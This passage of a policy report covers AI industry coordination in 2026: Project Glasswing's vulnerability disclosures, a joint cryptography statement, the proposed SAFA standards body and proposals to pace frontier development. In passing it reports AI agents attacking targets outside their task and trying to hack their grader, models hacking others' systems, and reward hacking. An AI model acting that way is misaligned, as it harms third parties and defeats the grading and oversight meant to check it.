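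| Patched | 75 |

Some of the reported flaws were unchecked because certain maintainers preferred to receive them immediately. Other maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and found it suspicious that the data showed so many flaws and so few patches. He objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

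Few of the flaws had been patched because Anthropic had reported many of them only recently, and maintainers normally have 90 days before anyone publishes the details. Mozilla's repairs are evidence from outside Anthropic that the model found real problems. But Schneier was right that nobody could check the total of 10,000, because it came from partners who had not yet described their findings publicly.

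The evidence suggests that Anthropic's Mythos was ahead of other models in April, but not for long afterwards. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. Mythos also did best on two academic benchmarks cited by Anthropic, though Anthropic had supported the development of both. According to Meserole, by the end of April a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of the institute's complex simulations and had the highest success rate for the amount of text it used.

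Defenders had only a short head start. In early June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It wrote that no developer it knew of, itself included, had safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later, when a hospital that had joined in June would barely have started its first scan. Amazon's researchers soon found a way past the model's safeguards.

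Glasswing changed what the partners did more clearly than any other initiative in this period, since they could not have used the model without it. It was less clearly cooperation among rivals, because Anthropic chose the members, set the conditions and expected to sell to them later. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run such work, but in October it moved the members into its own programme for security professionals. OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, so a company that makes important software may have to apply to both.

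OpenAI and Anthropic joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in August to warn that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks using AI. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes the group's call for "collective action" to protect critical infrastructure.

### The joint statement on cryptography

AI models were also becoming good at attacking the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two such attacks. One weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could describe them openly.

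The next discoveries did affect cryptography in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It cited private disclosures from AI companies, and eight large technology companies supported its call. Two days earlier Anthropic had published unrelated findings about post-quantum methods, which many people confused with those disclosures. The price of Bitcoin plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to judge the threat.

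OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards.

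The companies also announced several steps:

- They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.
- They were adding safeguards to keep their models, including those they use internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- They would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and their critical systems sooner.

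The statement did not identify the weakened standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, pointed out that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the flaws weaken the mathematical assumptions behind those standards or break them completely. That silence left room for rumours that banks were days from disaster, but naming a standard would show other researchers and other governments where to look. If two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, a third could probably do it too. That risk is a good reason to keep the details private for now, and it argues even more strongly for replacing the old cryptography quickly.

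The companies also used the statement to defend their research, arguing that American laboratories were not the only ones working on AI and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That may be true, but a company that wanted to avoid restrictions would also make this argument.

It is unclear how much the two companies told each other. They described separate discoveries and separate work with the government, and did not mention exchanging results. The White House circulated the statement together with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who reminded the companies of the commitments they had signed at the White House in September.

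Outsiders will be able to check little of what the companies promised. The exception is the move to post-quantum cryptography, at least for public websites and services, because anyone with the right software can see which kind of encryption a server offers. The companies have until the end of June 2027.

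## 2026: the plan for an industry standards body and the proposals to slow down

Companies that share jailbreaks can still each decide how much testing is enough. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would set common rules for testing models and reporting incidents. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publicly supported slower development. By 5 December the companies had not announced SAFA's launch or any joint limit on development, but Anthropic had independently delayed training its next model.

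### Hassabis's proposal

The idea came from the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States set up a standards body, paid for mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government. It would work roughly like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model that passes the threshold counts as frontier-class, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are open. Other models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
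2. The developer hands over a frontier model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Developers help to design the first tests. Later the body writes its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
4. Developers take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

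If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally "before year-end", according to Axios's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He had already briefed the Trump administration, European officials and other developers, and described the administration's response as "very positive". He called the government's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June "a bit of a wake-up call", because they showed that Washington had no settled procedure for handling a dangerous model.

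Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also asked for binding rules, but from an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. He also worried that political institutions move too slowly, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A privately run body might update its tests every few months, which few government agencies could do.

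### How FINRA works

Hassabis modeled his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that polices more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, mainly through fees. FINRA writes rules on how firms must treat customers, sends examiners to inspect their records, and punishes violations with fines, suspensions and lifetime bans. In 2021 it ordered Robinhood, which runs a popular share-trading app, to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation.

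FINRA can do this because the law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that disagrees with the SEC's decision can appeal to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't hold that power without government supervision.

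Congress authorised self-regulation of this kind in 1938 but did not require brokers to join until 1983. In the meantime, members of FINRA's predecessor could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other, which made it expensive to stay out. A voluntary body can therefore grow into a strong one, but FINRA's predecessor had the backing of a statute and a commercial advantage to offer members from its first year.

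### The draft order stalls

The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. This draft appears to be separate from the order on voluntary model reviews that Trump signed in June. The draft stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote instead that it had too little support inside the administration.

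Both explanations may be right, since two of the country's most powerful executives could easily have turned officials against the draft. But both come from The Information's unnamed sources, and the White House has not published the text. Trump needed little persuading. In May, when he called off the signing of the first version of the June order, he told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

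Afterwards the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The three companies had wanted federal oversight, so the decision to go ahead without the government was partly the government's own.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were in talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, and The Information reported the plan for SAFA on 24 September.

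### Incidents and resignations

Pressure on the companies grew over the summer. The worst incident was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described a swarm of agents that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He urged every developer to act as if the incident had been its own, since Anthropic and others had experienced milder ones.

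Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports both warnings. It also reports that Trump dismissed such warnings as "hoaxes" and that Huang called them irresponsible and unscientific.

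Hassabis published his proposal a week before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have inspired it. But the attack probably made his rivals more willing to join him. OpenAI especially had reason to show that it accepted outside rules. At the end of September the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other people's systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

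### What SAFA would do

Reports of the plan give SAFA four main tasks:

- It would support outside testing of models before release.
- It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific standards.
- It would decide what qualifications the auditors of models and companies need.

The third task could be the most valuable, since vague wording weakened many of those commitments. The White House pledges of 2023 set no minimum time for outside testing. A standard could require developers to give testers each new model three weeks before release, with its filters switched off, and to let them publish what they find. Anyone could then ask the testers whether a developer had complied. SAFA's founders have not published such a standard, so it is unclear how specific they intend to be.

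The work on auditors is the most urgent. The White House's deadline for hiring outside auditors is 31 December, and SAFA's founders hope to launch it at the end of the year or early in 2027. Companies will therefore have to choose auditors before SAFA has decided who is qualified. If SAFA later sets a high standard, some companies may have to replace their auditors.

SAFA's independence will depend partly on who runs it. The three companies have approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese account. Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June and was previously a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Other people under discussion for senior posts included Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor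 David Friedberg, though the companies had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

The working group also considered two experts as scientific advisers, both with possible conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, which tests models and would presumably want SAFA's accreditation. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, the government's testing office. Few people understand this kind of testing well, and most of them have worked with the companies. SAFA could require its advisers to stay out of decisions about their own organisations.

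### What is undecided

The companies have not decided who will belong to SAFA. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to face the first round of evaluations, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if one of their models crosses a threshold that SAFA itself would set.

The body's enforcement powers are also unknown. 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes the standards as voluntary. Voluntary standards can still have consequences if the body publicly names the companies that ignore them, but the reports do not mention any plan to do so.

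The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does this, but some members doubt it has the resources to keep up and want to add more tests on top of its work. Unlike SAFA, CAISI has access to classified information and doesn't depend on developers for money. But SAFA could publish its results, which officials reportedly told CAISI to stop doing. If both ran the same tests, developers would do the work twice and might quote whichever result looked better.

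Soon after the reports about SAFA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a more public agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. The same day, Trump ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". The one-page accord includes "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that it is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start".

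Meta and Nvidia signed the accord even though their chief executives had helped to stop the draft order. Both companies accepted the principle of outside evaluation when it came in a one-page document with no regulator. SAFA could supply the detail that the accord lacks, but then Meta and Nvidia would be following rules that three other companies had written.

### SAFA compared with FINRA

SAFA's founders still present it as a body like FINRA. The plan has lost several of the features that make FINRA effective:

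| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees from the firms it regulates | Mostly from the industry | Not announced |
| Government oversight | The SEC approves most rules and can overturn penalties | Federal oversight | None planned |
| Who must take part | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public | Volunteers at first, later every developer of a frontier model for the US market | Undecided, with voluntary standards |
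| Board | More public members than industry members | Mostly independent, with experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
| How it checks | Its examiners inspect firms and their records | It tests models before release | It supports outside testers and may also test models itself |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, bans and expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not announced |
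| Appeals | To the SEC and then a federal court | Not described | Not announced |

The lack of oversight matters most, because the penalties depend on oversight. A broker that FINRA expels has to close, but an AI developer that SAFA expelled could go on selling the same model to the same customers.

Oversight also gives a self-regulator some protection from antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a broker without giving him a hearing. No agency had the power to review that order, and the Supreme Court held that the exchange had violated the Sherman Act. Twelve years later the Court let the same exchange fix its members' commissions because the SEC supervised the rates. SAFA would be closer to the first case. Its members would run a considerable legal risk if they agreed to shun a developer whose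 model failed a test, so SAFA may end up weak partly because its lawyers advise against such agreements.

### Would it protect the leading companies?

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs rules but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them." Cohere competes with these companies and would gain from weaker rivals, but others in the industry have raised the same worry about SAFA, especially on behalf of open-weight developers.

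Companies have used safety standards to keep out competing products. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited hundreds of new members to a standards association, who then voted to keep plastic pipe out of its safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to what the steel pipe makers had done.

Hassabis answers that his rules would cover only the most capable models. Google would have to submit every flagship, while a small company with an ordinary model would be exempt. This answer works until the small company builds a frontier model, which would face tests that its competitors had helped to design and had already practised on. Hassabis planned for this with secret tests and a mostly independent board, but neither appears in the reports on SAFA.

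Being left out at first would spare open-weight developers such as Meta the cost of the first evaluations, but they would have no part in writing standards that might later apply to them. Some of those standards could be impossible for them to meet. Hassabis, for example, expects developers to help fix critical flaws after release, but a developer cannot fix copies of a model on other people's computers.

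Leaving out open models would also make little sense for safety, because testing before release matters most for a model that its developer can't withdraw afterwards. The omission is less dangerous for now because open models are some months behind the best closed ones. But Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models could have today's hacking abilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. If he is right, SAFA would need to include them soon.

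### Would anyone have to obey it?

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, formerly of Meta, also criticised it. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said of SAFA that companies and policymakers sometimes answer public worries by creating another organisation. The Forum's record partly supports this. All three of SAFA's founders already belong to the Forum, which in three years has published plenty of guidance without requiring its members to follow any of it.

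Supporters can reply that voluntary standards are only the first stage. Hassabis wanted to make the tests compulsory once they worked, and the White House asked the companies for a consensus before it would consider going further. Officials would find it easier to adopt a tested standard than to write one. But SAFA could also become an argument against legislation, since companies have often asked for time to show that a voluntary scheme works.

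SAFA's standards could also gain some legal force without a new federal law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and to explain how those frameworks take account of industry standards. SAFA could require its members to write its standards into their frameworks. If OpenAI's framework then said that testers would get three weeks with every new model, the state could sue if OpenAI gave them only one. OpenAI could later remove that commitment, but it would have to do so publicly.

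### From pausing to pacing

Hassabis's plan included a slower pace from the start. In July he endorsed a slowdown if the situation was serious enough and the leading developers slowed together. This was much weaker than earlier pledges by individual companies to stop, most of which those companies had weakened by then.

Amodei made the idea more specific on 12 September. He had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about how powerful AI might go wrong. Since current models can act as agents, deceive and cheat, he thought researchers could now use extra time well, and that another year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

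His other reason for urgency was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to control the results. His plan had three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each developer gives an outside team, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its promises, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
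2. *Coordination among democracies.* Developers agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with China and other authoritarian states, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step, which is the most useful part of the plan for judging any future agreement. The Seoul commitments gave companies no way to find out whether their rivals were being careful. A team of evaluators inside each company could tell them without revealing that company's secrets. Banks have long worked with resident government supervisors. Unlike a bank, which can't ask its supervisors to leave, Anthropic chose its evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement.

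Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's call. On 23 September Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Six days later the company introduced products meant to make its AI more capable and independent, so it is unclear what he expected OpenAI to do more slowly. He also said that OpenAI would delay its sale of shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is a more concrete sacrifice.

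Some critics were bothered that the proposal came from Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to go public. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in the lead. Amodei presented this as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company in second place might disagree, as might customers waiting for a cheaper competitor. Amodei's commercial interest doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it does mean that someone other than the leading company should set the pace, as Karpf argued.

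### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the pace of the most advanced models. One of the bills already before Congress would let the government limit how quickly models improve.

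He also announced what Anthropic was doing by itself:

- It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

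No incident had prompted the delay, Amodei wrote, and smaller-scale research would continue.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). In its model, the training delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. A small effect is to be expected, since other developers continue their work during the delay and Anthropic continues much of its own research.

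The estimate measures only the time gained. It leaves out what Anthropic's staff achieve in those six weeks, such as better protection against the theft of model weights, and any effect on other companies, which Amodei considers important. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. That is his own account. Other companies would also find it harder to copy a delay that sets them back than a practice that takes little effort.

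Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful developers can make it safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it. The value of a modest slowdown depends on that point, because slowing down gives people time to make AI safe if careful work can do so, but otherwise only delays the harm. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that careful work can't make AI safe, but he doesn't specify what evidence would convince it.

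### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measuring them

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits would rise over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

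This resembles the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul, except that all developers would share the same ones. A company could no longer use a rival's weaker rules as a reason to relax its own. But developers would need a way to tell when a model had reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

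Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If the words that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model predicts a passage of two words and gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4, which means the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a promise by developers not to go below a set perplexity without further safeguards.

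Any developer can calculate the measure quickly, and models that predict text better have generally been more capable in other ways. But it is an awkward guide to how far AI exceeds people, because even fairly small models overtook humans at predicting the next word years ago, long before they could do most human jobs.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

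If two companies had models with the same perplexity, just above the agreed minimum, one of them could use reinforcement learning to train its model on hacking exercises for months. The model would become far better at breaking into computers but no better at predicting ordinary text, so it would still comply. The other company would soon do the same. Models also often learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, by finding ways to earn the reward without doing the task. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore leave developers with models that are just as capable and less trustworthy.

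Kaplan objects to the measure, and the proposal could still work with a better one. Developers could combine perplexity with tests of specific abilities, or limit the computing power used in each stage of training. But the more measures they add, the longer they will argue about them. Anthropic and OpenAI would also each prefer a measure that leaves their own models room to improve.

### Acts and offers

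Almost everything that has already happened is the work of one company:

| Step | Who | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Begun, by its own account |
| Delay in pretraining the next model | Anthropic | Under way until at least January |
| Pause in general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | In force until the company is satisfied with its filters |
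| Wait of 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Anthropic | Announced as an experiment |
| Publication of perplexity figures | Anthropic | Done |
| Common limits on ability | OpenAI | Needs other developers to agree, and a measure they accept |
| Common standards and a slower pace | Amodei | Needs other developers, and governments to remove legal obstacles |
| Coordinated slowdown through a standards body | Hassabis | Needs a body with enough authority |
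| Agreement with China | Amodei | Needs both governments, which have taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents |

The steps Anthropic has taken on its own carry little antitrust risk, but they are easy to reverse. Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough and whether to start training in January, and a strong new model from a rival would give it a reason to hurry. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic could make the delay more credible by publicly confirming that no large training run took place.

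All the offers require competitors to agree, which antitrust law makes difficult. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would require government support. A shared limit on product capability could look like a restriction of output, and the subscribers are already suing over an alleged agreement to slow down. SAFA can't solve this problem while it has no government supervisor, but Congress could do so by passing the antitrust exception introduced in July or by setting the limits itself.
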